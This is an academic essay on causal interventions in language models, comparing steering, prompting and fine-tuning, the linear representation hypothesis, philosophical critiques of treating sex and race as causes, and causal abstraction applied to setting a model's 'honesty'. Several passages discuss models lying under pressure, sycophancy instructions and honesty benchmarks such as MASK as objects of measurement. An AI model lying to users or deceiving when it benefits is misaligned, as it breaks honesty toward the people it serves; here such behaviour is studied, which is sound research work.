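The same vector keeps imitating the prompt token for a certain family of activations at the token where the head computes its output, but outside that family the error can grow in proportion to the distance from it. Longer prompts also generally make the match less accurate. The proof holds the surrounding activations fixed and covers only one head in one layer. Because the vector is built to imitate a particular prompt token, the theorem doesn't imply that an honesty vector found by averaging will have the same effect as an honesty prompt.

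Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, ran a model on the same response with and without an instruction to be sycophantic, and subtracted the activations to measure the instruction's effect. It changed some tokens' activations a great deal and others hardly at all, while the usual steering methods push every token equally hard. They also trained a steering method that chooses its strength for each token, and it outperformed existing methods on three benchmarks. A fair comparison of prompting with steering would therefore have to match the concept's level at each token, because matching its average could hide large differences.

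Sometimes steering and prompting cannot reach the same level. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering towards personality traits scored 90.8 on average and prompting a Llama model scored 87.9, but for imitating public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1. The similar scores for personality traits make a comparison possible there, but they don't show whether the steered and prompted models would behave alike in other respects.

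There is less evidence about fine-tuning. Heyman and Vandeputte cite work suggesting that all three methods can be written as low-rank changes to the weights, meaning changes confined to a few directions. Methods that share this form can still have different effects.

### A variable that later computation responds to

Pearl's criterion for a cause applies quite directly to networks. A concept is a candidate cause if the network contains a variable that represents it and later computation responds to that variable. *From Weights to Activations* asserts that steering methods already meet the criteria for causal interventions, since they target specific variables and have predictable effects downstream. But an experiment from June 2026 shows that predictable effects are not enough to meet those criteria.

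In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) fine-tuned models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the resulting state after each one. The state included a bit, 0 or 1, that depended on the order of the moves. They then flipped the model's internal record of the bit and left the written text alone. In the cases where the flip made a difference, the model applied the next move to the flipped bit 80 per cent of the time under one set of rules and 91 per cent under another, compared with about 2 per cent for control edits of the same rank. When they swapped in a different next move, the answer usually changed accordingly, so the internal record works as a variable in Pearl's sense.

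Steering gave different results. Shih and colleagues gave models scrambled examples of a task, such as English words paired with the wrong Spanish ones, and added a vector computed from correct examples to the activations at one layer. For reference, they replaced the final token's activations at that layer and every later one with those from a correct prompt. The vector produced 82 per cent of the reference effect in Llama and, on a different task, 54 per cent in Qwen. But it was 26 times as long as the difference between the two prompts' activations in Llama, and 77 times as long in Qwen. Shortening the vector to the length of that difference left it with almost no effect, and copying in the correct activation at that layer alone did little either.

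So steering and prompting could produce the same answer without putting the model in the same state at that layer. They also differed when the researchers changed the labels that stood for the answers. The unedited models followed the new labels, while part of the steering effect still favoured the old ones. The steering experiments covered one task and one layer in each model, and the natural variable may sit elsewhere or be spread over several tokens. Still, measuring only how often the vector produced the right translation would have given no sign of these differences.

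### Concepts that can vary separately

A surgical change also requires that the other concepts can stay as they are. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) formalize this in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They define a concept as a factor that can change in isolation, and call two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Gender and language are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because an English word can't be changed into both a French word and a Russian word at once.

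Their theory concerns the final layer, where the probability of each next word y is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)). Here λ is the activation and γ(y) is a fixed vector for that word. The log odds of "queen" against "king" are therefore λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)). Suppose this difference between word vectors is (1, 0), and the difference between "King" and "king" is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to λ raises the log odds of "queen" against "king" by 1, but it also raises the log odds of "King" against "king" by 1. The edit that changes gender without changing capitalization is (1, −1), even though the vectors for "queen" and "king" differ by (1, 0), because it raises the log odds of "queen" by 1 and leaves those of "King" unchanged.

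To find such edits, Park and colleagues replace the dot product with a causal inner product, aᵀMb, under which separable concepts are at right angles. In the toy case, the matrix M with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2) gives zero for the two concepts, and multiplying (1, 0) by M gives the surgical edit (1, −1). For a real model, they use the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors as M. This choice assumes that, for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, knowing whether it is French gives little information about whether it refers to a woman.

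There is no special reason to measure lengths and angles with the ordinary dot product. If we stretch the word vectors along one direction and shrink the activations to compensate, every probability stays the same, but the angles between concepts change. This makes it hard to equate Pearl's smallest change with the shortest edit, because which edit is shortest depends on the choice of coordinates.

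In tests on LLaMA-2, 26 of 27 concepts had a shared direction. The exception was the relation of a thing to its part. After "Long live the", a strong enough gender edit made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five. Across the test sentences, the same edit left the odds of "King" relative to "king" roughly unchanged.

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park and colleagues later extended the theory to more than 900 concepts without natural opposites, such as whether a text is about an animal. But *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the right angles appear almost everywhere, even where they should not. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that this happens because random vectors in spaces with thousands of dimensions are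 nearly at right angles anyway, and rescaling by the covariance can produce right angles without any causal separability. A right angle is therefore poor evidence that two concepts are separable, and a better test is to change one concept and see whether the other moves.

Lee and colleagues add that models represent some concepts in other shapes, such as a circle for the days of the week, and that steering usually works best in the middle layers, which the theory doesn't cover. They want any claim about a linear representation to name the model, the layer, the feature and the data.

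Honesty fits this framework badly. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that truthfulness does not correspond to particular pairs of words, so there is no pair like "king" and "queen" to start from. It is also unclear which concepts honesty can be separated from. When a model doesn't know the answer to a question, an honest reply can't sound certain, so honesty and expressed confidence can't vary independently.

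### Is honesty a list of factors?

Pearl concedes that BMI is a coarse proxy and says that obesity should ideally be "a vector of many factors", some of them hard to measure. He also grants that a partly specified action, such as "paint the wall red or blue", leads to a range of outcomes unless one adds further assumptions. "Set BMI to 30" seems to be such an action, since many combinations of fat and muscle satisfy it. In practice, Pearl and Hernán both ask for more detail than the word "obesity" supplies, though Hernán wants detail about the method and Pearl wants it about the state.

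The philosopher Nancy Cartwright doubts that people need to know the ideal effect. As Pearl reports her objection, someone evaluating a policy wants to know what would happen if it were put in place, including changes nobody foresaw. Pearl answers that his methods can handle a policy with side effects as long as the causal model describes them, and that the ideal effect is still worth knowing. Cartwright's objection is stronger for a company about to release a steered model, because users get all of the vector's effects and nobody has described the side effects. Pearl's answer is more useful to researchers deciding what to work on. If increasing honesty alone wouldn't stop a model from writing insecure code, they don't need to look for a cleaner honesty vector to fix the code.

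But nobody can say what a clean increase in honesty would be without knowing which factors to increase. These might include what MASK measures, volunteering important facts (as in the car sale), avoiding statements that are true but misleading, and admitting ignorance. An edit could improve what MASK measures and leave the rest unchanged. "Make the model honest" would then resemble "paint the wall red or blue", and would again have a range of possible effects, depending on which factors the edit changed.

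The agreement test could help complete the list. If two edits set every listed factor to the same level and the model still behaves differently under each, then either a factor is missing or one of the edits has a side effect. Deciding which it is requires judging whether the difference is part of honesty, and experiments on activations cannot settle that. A short list may also not exist. Whether a statement is honest depends on what the model takes to be true, what it expects the listener to infer and what the listener has a right to know. If honesty involves most of what a model computes about a conversation, an edit that sets honesty could leave little else unchanged.

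## The view that gender consists partly of what it is said to cause

Pearl counts sex as a cause because it affects hormone levels and height. People who study discrimination care more about other things associated with sex, such as which subjects students choose and how employers are likely to treat them. Some philosophers and legal scholars argue that many of these are part of what it is to be a man or a woman in a particular society, rather than effects of sex. On this view, someone who imagines changing a person's sex and nothing else leaves part of that person's sex unchanged. A researcher who removes gender from a language model's assessment of a job applicant has to decide what else to remove with it.

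### The Berkeley admissions figures

*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) develops the argument from a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44 per cent of the men who applied and 35 per cent of the women. Within departments, though, women did about as well as men, and sometimes slightly better. Women had applied more often to departments with few places per applicant. Suppose, for simplicity, that one department admits 60 per cent of its applicants and another admits 20 per cent, whatever their sex. If 60 per cent of the men apply to the easier department, the rate for men is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 20 = 44 per cent. If 37.5 per cent of the women do, the rate for women is 35 per cent.

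Pearl's diagram has three arrows: from sex (S) to department choice (D), from department choice to admission (A), and from sex directly to admission. In equations, D = f(S) and A = g(S, D). The direct arrow represents discrimination by the people who decide on applications. To measure it, one could set every applicant's department to mathematics, then compare admissions when every form says "male" with admissions when every form says "female". As noted in the online magazine Phenomenal World (2019), Pearl cites in support a court ruling that the question in an employment case is whether the employer would have done the same if the employee's race had been different and everything else had been the same. Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, in *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination*, recommend tests of this kind for auditing algorithms. They cite Berkeley as a case in which a closer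 causal analysis found no actual discrimination.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to the diagram itself. Setting the department while leaving the direct arrow unchanged is legitimate only if the two mechanisms are modular. Modularity requires a bare trait they call "Sex-On-Its-Own", which would exist and have its effects whatever departments men and women applied to. It also requires the meaning of sex to stay the same when those application patterns change.

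Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that sex as a social status works like this. In our society, more men than women apply to study mathematics, and people associate mathematics with men. They take such facts to be part of what being a man or a woman amounts to. In a world where both sexes applied at equal rates, mathematics would no longer be "a male-y thing", and a woman who applied to study it would be doing something different from what she does now. How the committee would treat women in that world is therefore a different question, and the answer wouldn't show whether the committee discriminated in this one.

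### Catholics and attached earlobes

The argument depends on the difference between causing something and being part of it. Causes come before their effects, while a constitutive relation holds at a single moment. Two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom don't cause a water molecule, because together they are the molecule. If a chemist removes one hydrogen atom to study its effect on water, what remains is no longer water and behaves differently.

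Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think most people already see religion this way. Suppose a diagram has arrows from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass, believing in the resurrection and accepting the Pope's infallibility. If the arrows were modular, all Catholics could start attending a Saturday service at a Jewish temple, and "Catholic" would still mean what it does now and have all its other effects. Their claim is about the category, so individual Catholics can differ. Clara, a character they invented, rejects the Pope and hasn't attended Mass since she was six, but she is still a Catholic.

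They use earlobes to argue that sex, too, must be more than a physical trait. An admissions officer might turn down applicants with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This may be mean and irrational, but it isn't what worries people about discrimination, because attached earlobes have no social meaning. If parents and teachers steered children with attached earlobes away from mathematics, the officer's decision would become a more serious kind of wrong. So the direct arrow from sex to admission represents something objectionable only because of the social patterns that the diagram assigns to other arrows.

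Kohler-Hausmann (2019) makes a similar point about race in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, arguing that discrimination is a "thick ethical concept", Bernard Williams's term for a concept that both describes and judges an act. To apply it, one needs to know what a category means in a society and have a view about which ways of acting on that meaning are wrong, and a calculation of causal dependence can't provide either.

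The earlobe argument explains well why sex discrimination is a distinct kind of wrong, but it does less to show that the social patterns are not also causes. For example, a girl might hear for years that mathematics is for boys and then apply to study history. That association may be part of what being a girl means in her society, but it also came before her choice and helped cause it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that many supposed effects of sex are constitutive, but they don't give a method for deciding which.

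The strength of the objection also depends on how much the imagined change covers. The meaning of an insult depends on a whole community of speakers, but anyone can replace an insult with a compliment in one sentence and see how the listener reacts. Similarly, changing "female" to "male" on one application doesn't change how male a field mathematics is. The objection is much stronger against a counterfactual in which all women choose their departments as men do.

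### The employee who married Bill

Even a change to a single person can be ambiguous. Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman discuss United States Supreme Court cases about whether firing someone for being gay was sex discrimination in *What Taylor Swift and Beyoncé Teach Us About Sex and Causes*. A lawyer for the employees asked the court to imagine a man and a woman who had each married a man called Bill. Their employer fires the man and gives the woman a few days off to celebrate. If the man had been a woman, he would have kept his job, so this looks like sex discrimination.

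The employers argued that a man attracted to men should instead be compared with a woman attracted to women, whom they would also have fired. The first comparison holds the partner's sex fixed and changes whether the couple is same-sex, while the second does the reverse. Nobody can hold both fixed while changing the employee's sex, just as nobody can change total cholesterol while holding both LDL and HDL fixed. Dembroff and colleagues conclude that each side chose its comparison according to what it already thought employers should be free to do.

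They extend the point to features that can stay physically the same. A dress that meets other people's expectations on a woman defies them on a man. So "the same person in the same dress, but male" keeps the clothing but changes what it means to an employer.

Statistical adjustment doesn't remove the choice. Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019) describes several possible white counterparts for Jamal, a Black pupil with a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly Black school. One is Greg, a white pupil at the same school with the same 3.7. Another Greg has 3.9, which allows for the average gap between Black and white pupils at that school. A third attends a mostly white school nearby and has 3.82, which allows for the national gap. The data support each of these gaps, so choosing between the Gregs requires a view of what would be fair to Jamal.

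### What an employer perceives

In 2011, the statisticians James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed a way around Holland's rule. They ask what an employer would have done if the employer had perceived the applicant's race differently, rather than what would have happened to an applicant of another race. This makes the employer the unit and the perception the treatment. An employer could receive either treatment and still be the same employer.

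The résumé experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, in which White-sounding names drew about 50 per cent more callbacks than Black-sounding ones, fits this scheme. Maya Sen and Omar Wasow, whom Kohler-Hausmann quotes, prefer to call the treatment a signal about race. An experimenter chooses the name on a résumé but can't control what the employer infers from it, and seldom learns what the employer inferred.

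According to Kohler-Hausmann, the scheme has to assume that each employer has a single, definite concept of Black and of White, that different employers have the same ones, and that "how the perception is created does not matter". The last assumption is the consistency condition again. If an employer reacts differently to a Black-sounding name than to a photograph of a Black applicant, "perceiving the applicant as Black" covers at least two treatments.

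In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) represent a perception of race as a list of beliefs rather than the registering of a bare fact. One of these beliefs might be that Black people run a higher lifetime risk of arrest than White people. Suppose a prosecutor who holds that belief reads the files of two men, one Black and one White, neither of whom has any previous arrests. The Black man's record will seem unexpectedly clean. If the police arrested both men in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, the White man will seem out of place. Making the files identical therefore makes the men more alike in one respect and less alike in another.

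Pearl's equation A = g(S, D) can represent this as an ordinary interaction, in which the effect of an arrest record depends on race, because g can combine its inputs in any way. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject that description because they don't think the prosecutor has two separate perceptions to combine. They compare the prosecutor's perception to reading the word "effect", which nobody would analyse as reading "e" and "ffect" and letting the two interact. They also cite experiments by Kunda and Thagard, who found that people tend to see a push as violent if a Black man does it, and less so if a White man does.

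Hu and Kohler-Hausmann acknowledge that whether prosecutors perceive race and record together is partly an empirical question. They also do not want to abandon résumé experiments. Kohler-Hausmann regards such studies as good evidence of discrimination because most people believe that employers should treat equal résumés equally, not because the studies isolate race.

### Bundles, signals and a basketball question

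Others give up on estimating the effect of race or gender as a whole and study something narrower. Sen and Wasow describe race as a "bundle of sticks". An experimenter can vary some of the sticks, such as a name or a neighbourhood, one at a time. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger proposes manipulating signals, variables that reliably track a trait nobody can manipulate. An employer may rely on such a signal without access to the trait itself.

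Suk and Lyu (2026), in *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness*, apply the same strategy to exams. In the 1980s, about 27 per cent more boys than girls correctly answered a question about basketball on the SAT, an American college admissions test. This was the largest gap between the sexes on the test. Suk and Lyu ask how a girl would have done with as much exposure to sport as boys typically have, rather than how she would have done had she been a boy. Other researchers had already used the method to split smoking into nicotine and everything else in a cigarette, and to ask how each part affects the heart.

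The narrower question is useful in practice, because an examiner who finds that exposure to sport explains the gap can rewrite the exam question. Asking it also avoids any dispute about what gender is. But someone still has to choose the components, and the effect of one component may depend on the others. A Black-sounding name may have a different effect on a résumé that lists an expensive private school than on one that lists Jamal's school.

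### An effect that lets other things vary

*Which Effect of Race?* (Leavitt, July 2026) argues that the critics of causal models and the researchers who vary one signal at a time both wrongly assume that a causal effect must hold everything else equal. The critics infer from this that race as a social category has no such effect, and the researchers settle for the effect of a cue.

Let y(z, v) be one decision-maker's response to a person of race z with other features v. The all-else-equal effect compares y(1, v) with y(0, v). Comparing y(1, v) with y(0, v′), where the other features also differ, still compares two potential outcomes of the same decision-maker. One can therefore average y(1, v) over the features usual in one group, average y(0, v′) over those usual in the other, and subtract. Leavitt calls the result a within-race effect. An experiment that randomly assigns every combination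 of race and features can estimate either effect.

Leavitt reanalysed an experiment in which Hispanic Americans rated an invented politician from 0 to 1. The politician was either Anglo or Hispanic and, in the conditions used here, spoke two sentences of Spanish with either an American or a native accent. The weights come from real candidates for the House of Representatives who had advertised in Spanish.

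| Candidate | Rating with American accent | Rating with native accent | Real candidates with native accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anglo | 0.49 | 0.63 | 4% |
| Hispanic | 0.49 | 0.62 | 83% |

With accent held equal, the estimated effect of ethnicity was close to zero, at −0.01. To get the within-race effect, Leavitt weighted each group's ratings by the share of its real candidates who have each accent. The Anglo average is 0.96 × 0.49 + 0.04 × 0.63, or about 0.50. The Hispanic average is 0.17 × 0.49 + 0.83 × 0.62, or about 0.60. The effect is 0.10, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.15. So the same data show no preference for Hispanic candidates if accent is held equal, but a clear one if accent varies as it does among real candidates.

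The second figure is as causal as the first, because respondents were randomly assigned to recordings. But all of it comes from the accent, since an Anglo politician with a native accent did just as well. Whether 0.10 is an effect of being Hispanic therefore depends on whether sounding Hispanic is part of being Hispanic. Leavitt accepts this and treats the choice of whether to count accent as a claim about what the category is. The answer also depends on whose speech one uses to set the weights, much as Jamal's counterpart depends on which gap one uses.

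These comparisons make sense only if researchers can combine race freely with the other features. Leavitt argues that they can, because descent determines who counts as Black or White. A White man arrested in Brownsville may be unexpected, but he is still White. This seems a good answer to the charge that all-else-equal comparisons are incoherent, but it doesn't address the milder complaint that researchers compare unusual members of each group and then report the result as the effect of race.

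### A perception that researchers can set

When Karvonen and Marks shift a model's gender component to the midpoint, they change something that resembles an employer's perception of the applicant. Greiner and Rubin's scheme therefore applies, with one run of the model in place of the employer. The same model can process the same résumé twice, with the component set to the average for women and then to the average for men, which answers Holland's objection. Researchers also have an advantage over Sen and Wasow's experimenter, who controls only the signal, because they can set the encoding that the signal produces.

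Researchers can also test what Greiner and Rubin had to assume. A woman's name, the word "she" and an edit could each bring the gender component to the same value. If the model then gave the same verdict in all three cases, that would be evidence that it doesn't matter how the component reached that value. If the verdicts differed, the name or the pronoun would be affecting the verdict by some other route.

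A component along a gender direction only partly resembles an employer's perception of an applicant's gender. An employer who perceives an applicant as a woman holds a belief and can usually report it. The component is a number that separates two sets of texts, and the model may make little use of it. The model may also encode gender separately at many tokens and layers, so that no single number corresponds to the employer's impression.

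Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's claim that people perceive race together with other things suggests a further experiment. Suppose a model treats a two-year employment gap on a résumé as parental leave if the applicant is a woman and as unemployment if the applicant is a man. Editing the gender component in an early layer could change how later layers interpret the gap. The same edit in a late layer might leave the interpretation unchanged, because the model had already encoded "parental leave". If so, "the effect of gender with the employment gap held equal" would mean different things at different layers. Researchers can measure this directly in a network, whereas psychologists have to infer it from what people say and do.

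The distinction between Clara and Catholicism also has a counterpart here. Editing the activations in one run changes how the model encodes one applicant, but it doesn't change the model's weights or the associations between men and mathematics that the model learned from its training text. Retraining the model until it no longer associated mathematics with men would be more like changing the category. The old gender direction might then have different effects or none, so comparing "the effect of gender" before and after retraining would require defining the direction again.

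### Which texts stand for women

Even if researchers can set a model's encoding of gender, what it encodes depends on the two sets of texts they choose to derive the gender direction. The sets could differ only in names, or only in pronouns. They could also be real biographies of men and women, which would differ in colleges, careers and hobbies too.

An invented example with two numbers per activation shows how much this can matter. The first number reflects names and pronouns, and is 1 for women and −1 for men. The second reflects the applicant's career, and is 1 for careers typical of women and −1 for careers typical of men. One researcher uses pairs of texts identical except for the name. The average difference is (2, 0), so the direction is (1, 0). A second researcher uses real biographies, in which seven out of eight people have a career typical of their sex. Women average (1, 0.75)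 and men average (−1, −0.75). The difference is (2, 1.5), so the direction is (0.8, 0.6). Both researchers make an affine edit to the midpoint, which is 0 in each case.

| Applicant | Before | Edit from name pairs | Edit from biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, career typical of women | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (−0.12, 0.16) |
| Woman, career typical of men | (1, −1) | (0, −1) | (0.84, −1.12) |
| Man, career typical of women | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (−0.84, 1.12) |
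| Man, career typical of men | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) | (0.12, −0.16) |

The edit from name pairs makes men and women with the same career identical but leaves the career information unchanged, so a model that marked down careers typical of women would still do so. The edit from biographies removes most of the career information from typical applicants. But it hardly changes a woman with a career typical of men, because she was already close to neutral along this direction. Her first number falls only from 1 to 0.84, so the model could still treat her as a woman. Yet each researcher's own probe reads 0 for all four applicants, so each researcher could report having removed gender.

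The name pairs correspond to Leavitt's all-else-equal effect, and the biographies to the within-race effect. A company that wants the same verdict when only the name changes has reason to use name pairs. One that wants to stop penalising women for the careers women tend to have might prefer biographies, although it would lose information about experience that could be relevant. Colleges are awkward because a degree from a women's college is both a qualification and a strong sign of the applicant's sex, and a direction from name pairs may not capture that sign. Researchers have tested language models on a similar problem, using résumés in which only college affiliations hinted at an applicant's background.

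Both edits are still well defined, and each has definite, measurable effects on the model's recommendations. The constitutive argument is an objection to the label "gender", because readers can't tell from it whether the edit also covered careers, as they could from "the average difference between these texts". A stronger form of the argument would deny that a causal model can include both gender and its parts. One reply treats concepts as summaries of lower-level features and puts gender and its parts in separate models.

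### Honesty and its parts

The earlobe argument doesn't apply to honesty, because honesty is not a social status. According to that argument, whether it is wrong to treat people differently because of a trait depends on how society treats people who have it. People's expectations about how honest models behave don't make a model honest. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's claims about history and inequality therefore have no obvious counterpart for honesty.

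Their distinction between causing something and being part of it does carry over. Kohler-Hausmann illustrates it with a wine glass that breaks when a spoon strikes it. The glass broke partly because it was fragile, but its fragility is a matter of its molecular structure, not an earlier event like the blow. Honesty is also a disposition, and telling the truth under pressure is part of what it is for a model to be honest, so it is misleading to draw a causal arrow from honesty to truthful answers. An honest model might lie once, just as Clara can skip Mass, but nobody could keep a model's honesty high while setting it to lie whenever lying would benefit it.

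This affects how to read a steering result. If a vector raises a model's score on MASK, it has changed behaviour that is part of honesty, rather than first increasing honesty and thereby raising the score. But "making the model more honest made its code safer" could be a real causal claim, because safe code is not part of honesty. Admitting to a known bug might be part of honesty, though, so a measure of safety that counted such admissions would mix honesty with safety.

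Honesty also depends on social conventions, though in a more limited way than gender does. Williams includes the lie among his examples of thick ethical concepts. A poker player who bluffs creates a false belief on purpose, but nobody at the table considers it dishonest, because the rules allow it. An actor who says "I am the Prince of Denmark" isn't lying either. A vector that made a model say fewer false things might also make it worse at poker and at fiction. Whether the change counted as more honesty would depend on practices outside the network.

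The comparison with an employer's perception fails for honesty. A gender direction concerns an applicant the model is assessing. A model can encode other speakers' honesty in much the same way, and a researcher who used stories about honest and dishonest people might find a direction that represents the honesty of those people. Adding this direction could lead the model to rate a witness as more trustworthy or to write dialogue for a candid character, but it need not change what the model itself asserts when a prompt gives it a reason to deceive the user.

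## The view that a concept is a summary of lower-level features

Nobody can repaint a crimson ball turquoise and leave it red, because crimson is a shade of red. A causal diagram with separate variables for an object's shade and its colour therefore has the same problem as a diagram of gender and its parts. Yet people readily say that colours cause things, such as drivers stopping at a red light. Some philosophers and computer scientists therefore put shade and colour in two separate causal models and write a rule for translating one into the other. This approach, called causal abstraction, gives a fairly exact account of what it would take to set a network's honesty to high. Its weakness is the translation rule, because researchers using a sufficiently flexible rule can find almost any concept in almost any network.

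### The bird that pecks at red

The standard example, from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, is a bird trained to peck at anything red. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) describes this bird with two models. The detailed model has one variable for an object's shade (crimson, scarlet, cyan or turquoise) and another for whether the bird pecks. The simple model has the same pecking variable, but its colour variable can only be red or blue. An alignment is a function that translates the detailed model into the simple one. Here it maps crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue.

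Suppose someone paints a crimson ball cyan. We can work out the result in the detailed model, where the bird doesn't peck at cyan, and translate it as "blue, no peck". We can also translate the intervention first, from "paint it cyan" to "set the colour to blue", and work out the result in the simple model, which is again "blue, no peck". The alignment is causally consistent if both routes give the same result for every intervention it covers, and the simple model is then an abstraction of the detailed one. If τ translates states and ω translates interventions, the condition is that τ(result of I) = result of ω(I) for every such intervention I.

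A pickier bird, which pecks at crimson but not at scarlet, breaks the condition.

| Shade | Translation | Bird trained on red | Pickier bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimson | Red | Pecks | Pecks |
| Scarlet | Red | Pecks | Doesn't peck |
| Cyan | Blue | Doesn't peck | Doesn't peck |
| Turquoise | Blue | Doesn't peck | Doesn't peck |

The pickier bird pecks at crimson but not at scarlet, so setting the colour to red has no single effect on it, just as lowering total cholesterol had no single effect on the risk of heart disease. The simple model has only one value for red, so whichever response it predicts will be wrong for one of the two shades. A researcher could fix the alignment by splitting red into two values, but this would make the model less simple.

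Perfect consistency is rare outside invented examples, so Mossé and colleagues also describe an approximate version. An alignment passes if the average effect of the detailed interventions is very close to the individual effects of almost all of them. If a bird pecks at 19 out of 20 shades of red, the average is 0.95, which is nearly right for 19 of them. If it pecks at 10 out of 20, the average is 0.5, which is far from the effect of any individual shade.

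### Race in one model and its parts in another

Mossé and colleagues use this framework to answer the modularity problem, the objection that nobody can change race while leaving its parts as they were. They think critics and defenders of causal models have both assumed that all the variables belong in a single model. Mossé and colleagues instead put race in a simple model and features such as names, appearance, ancestry and education in a detailed one. Each model has to be modular by itself, but nobody has to be able to change race without changing any of its parts, any more than a painter has to change a ball's colour without changing its shade. Changing someone's race in the simple model means changing enough in the detailed model that the alignment assigns the person a different race.

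The alignment therefore has to specify what counts as race. Someone who thinks race consists only of ancestry and appearance will write down a different alignment from someone who thinks social position is part of it, and other people can then see the disagreement and argue about it.

Some possible objections are factual. Changing the name on a résumé from Greg to Jamal reveals the effect of race only if other changes that, under the alignment, count as the same change in race have about the same effect. For example, changing the university from Harvard to Howard, which is historically Black, would also usually change the race people associate with the résumé. If that changed the number of callbacks by a very different amount than the name change did, the name change would not reveal the effect of race, and race would be like the colour red for the pickier bird. Mossé and colleagues regard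 this as largely an empirical question, and leave open whether any plausible alignment would be consistent across many settings.

Other objections are moral, because someone has to decide which people to compare. Suppose an experimenter sends a man and a woman to the same job interviews, both wearing skirts. In a single causal model, holding the skirt fixed implies that clothing isn't part of gender, which is an odd assumption for an experiment about gendered expectations. With two models, the experimenter can count clothing as part of gender and still hold it fixed, to compare women who conform to those expectations with men who don't. The alignment doesn't determine whether employers owe these two applicants the same treatment, which is a question about fairness.

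Separate models also help distinguish two questions that are easy to confuse. Mossé and colleagues discuss Oona, a child whose parents won't let her watch *Game of Thrones*. To ask whether they would let her watch it if she were an adult, we change Oona's features and keep the alignment. We change the alignment itself if we ask whether they would let her watch it if people had different ideas about childhood. Both are causal questions, though critics of causal models have often presented the role of social norms as an alternative to causal explanation.

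This is a good answer to the claim that causal models can't represent race at all, but it doesn't make it any easier to choose what to vary. The dispute over the employee who married Bill, for instance, becomes a dispute over whether "man who conforms to expectations" and "man who doesn't" should be separate values of the gender variable. Consistency gives one reason to separate them, since an alignment that groups people whom employers treat very differently will predict badly.

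### Swapping activations between runs

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) applies the same theory to neural networks. The detailed model is the network, with a variable for every neuron. The simple model is an algorithm a person could follow. The main example is a task with two pairs of shapes, where the right answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm checks whether the first pair matches (A) and whether the second pair matches (B), then answers "true" if A and B are the same.

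A network might get the right answers without computing anything like A or B. To find out, researchers use interchange interventions, in which they copy part of one run into another:

1. Run the network on a base input, such as pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "false".
2. Run it on a source input, such as square, pentagon, triangle, triangle, where the first pair doesn't match.
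3. Run it on the base input again, but overwrite the neurons that supposedly hold A with their values from the source run.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm. Now A and B both mean "no match", so the answer should change to "true".
5. Check whether the network also answers "true".

Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand that matched the algorithm on every swap. An advantage of swapping is that the network produces the copied values for some input, which is often untrue of values a researcher makes up.

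Networks that learn from data seldom keep A in its own set of neurons. Suppose that two neurons encode A along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and B along (−0.8, 0.6). With A = 1 and B = 0 the activation is (0.6, 0.8), and with A = 0 and B = 1 it is (−0.8, 0.6). Copying the first neuron's value from the second activation into the first gives (−0.8, 0.8), where A is 0.16 instead of the intended 0 and B has changed from 0 to 1.12. Copying only the component along (0.6, 0.8) gives (0, 0), which sets A to 0 and leaves B at 0. This second swap is an affine edit whose target value comes from another run.

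Distributed alignment search is a method for finding such directions. Researchers choose an algorithm and decide how many dimensions each of its variables may occupy. They start with an arbitrary rotation of the activation space. For many pairs of inputs, they rotate both activations, swap the coordinates assigned to a variable, rotate back and run the rest of the network. Guided only by the network's answers, they then adjust the rotation, but not the network's weights, to bring those answers closer to the algorithm's. Finally, they measure accuracy on pairs that they didn't use in the search.

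Erasure and steering both fit into this framework, but they establish less than a successful swap does. Geiger and colleagues model erasure with three variables: the input, the output and a switch for whether the concept has been erased. Their model has no variable for the concept itself or its possible values, so an erasure experiment can show that a network needs some information for a task, but not how the network uses it.

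A researcher who can successfully swap a variable can also steer the network with it, but the reverse isn't true. A steering vector may act along a direction where the activation is the same for every input. Swapping that component between inputs would do nothing, but adding a large amount to it could change the output a lot. One could write an alignment that translates "add four units of this vector" as "set honesty to high". That alignment might describe how to control the network, but we would learn little from it about how the network reasons when nobody is steering it.

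### Setting honesty to high

On this theory, someone who reports having set a model's honesty to high needs a stated alignment, which defines which internal states count as high honesty, and a simple model in which honesty affects behaviour. The alignment might count honesty as high whenever the component along a direction u at layer 20 is at least 4. The simple model might predict that a model with high honesty lies 10 per cent of the time under pressure.

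Every edit that the alignment maps to high honesty should then lead to about 10 per cent. This extends the earlier comparison of prompting, steering and fine-tuning to every edit that brings the component along u to at least 4, whatever it does to the other 5,119 dimensions. If some of these edits led to 10 per cent and others to 45, the alignment would be grouping states that have different effects, as "red" does for the pickier bird. The researcher could then split the variable, for instance into firmness and frankness of tone, and claim only to have increased one of them.

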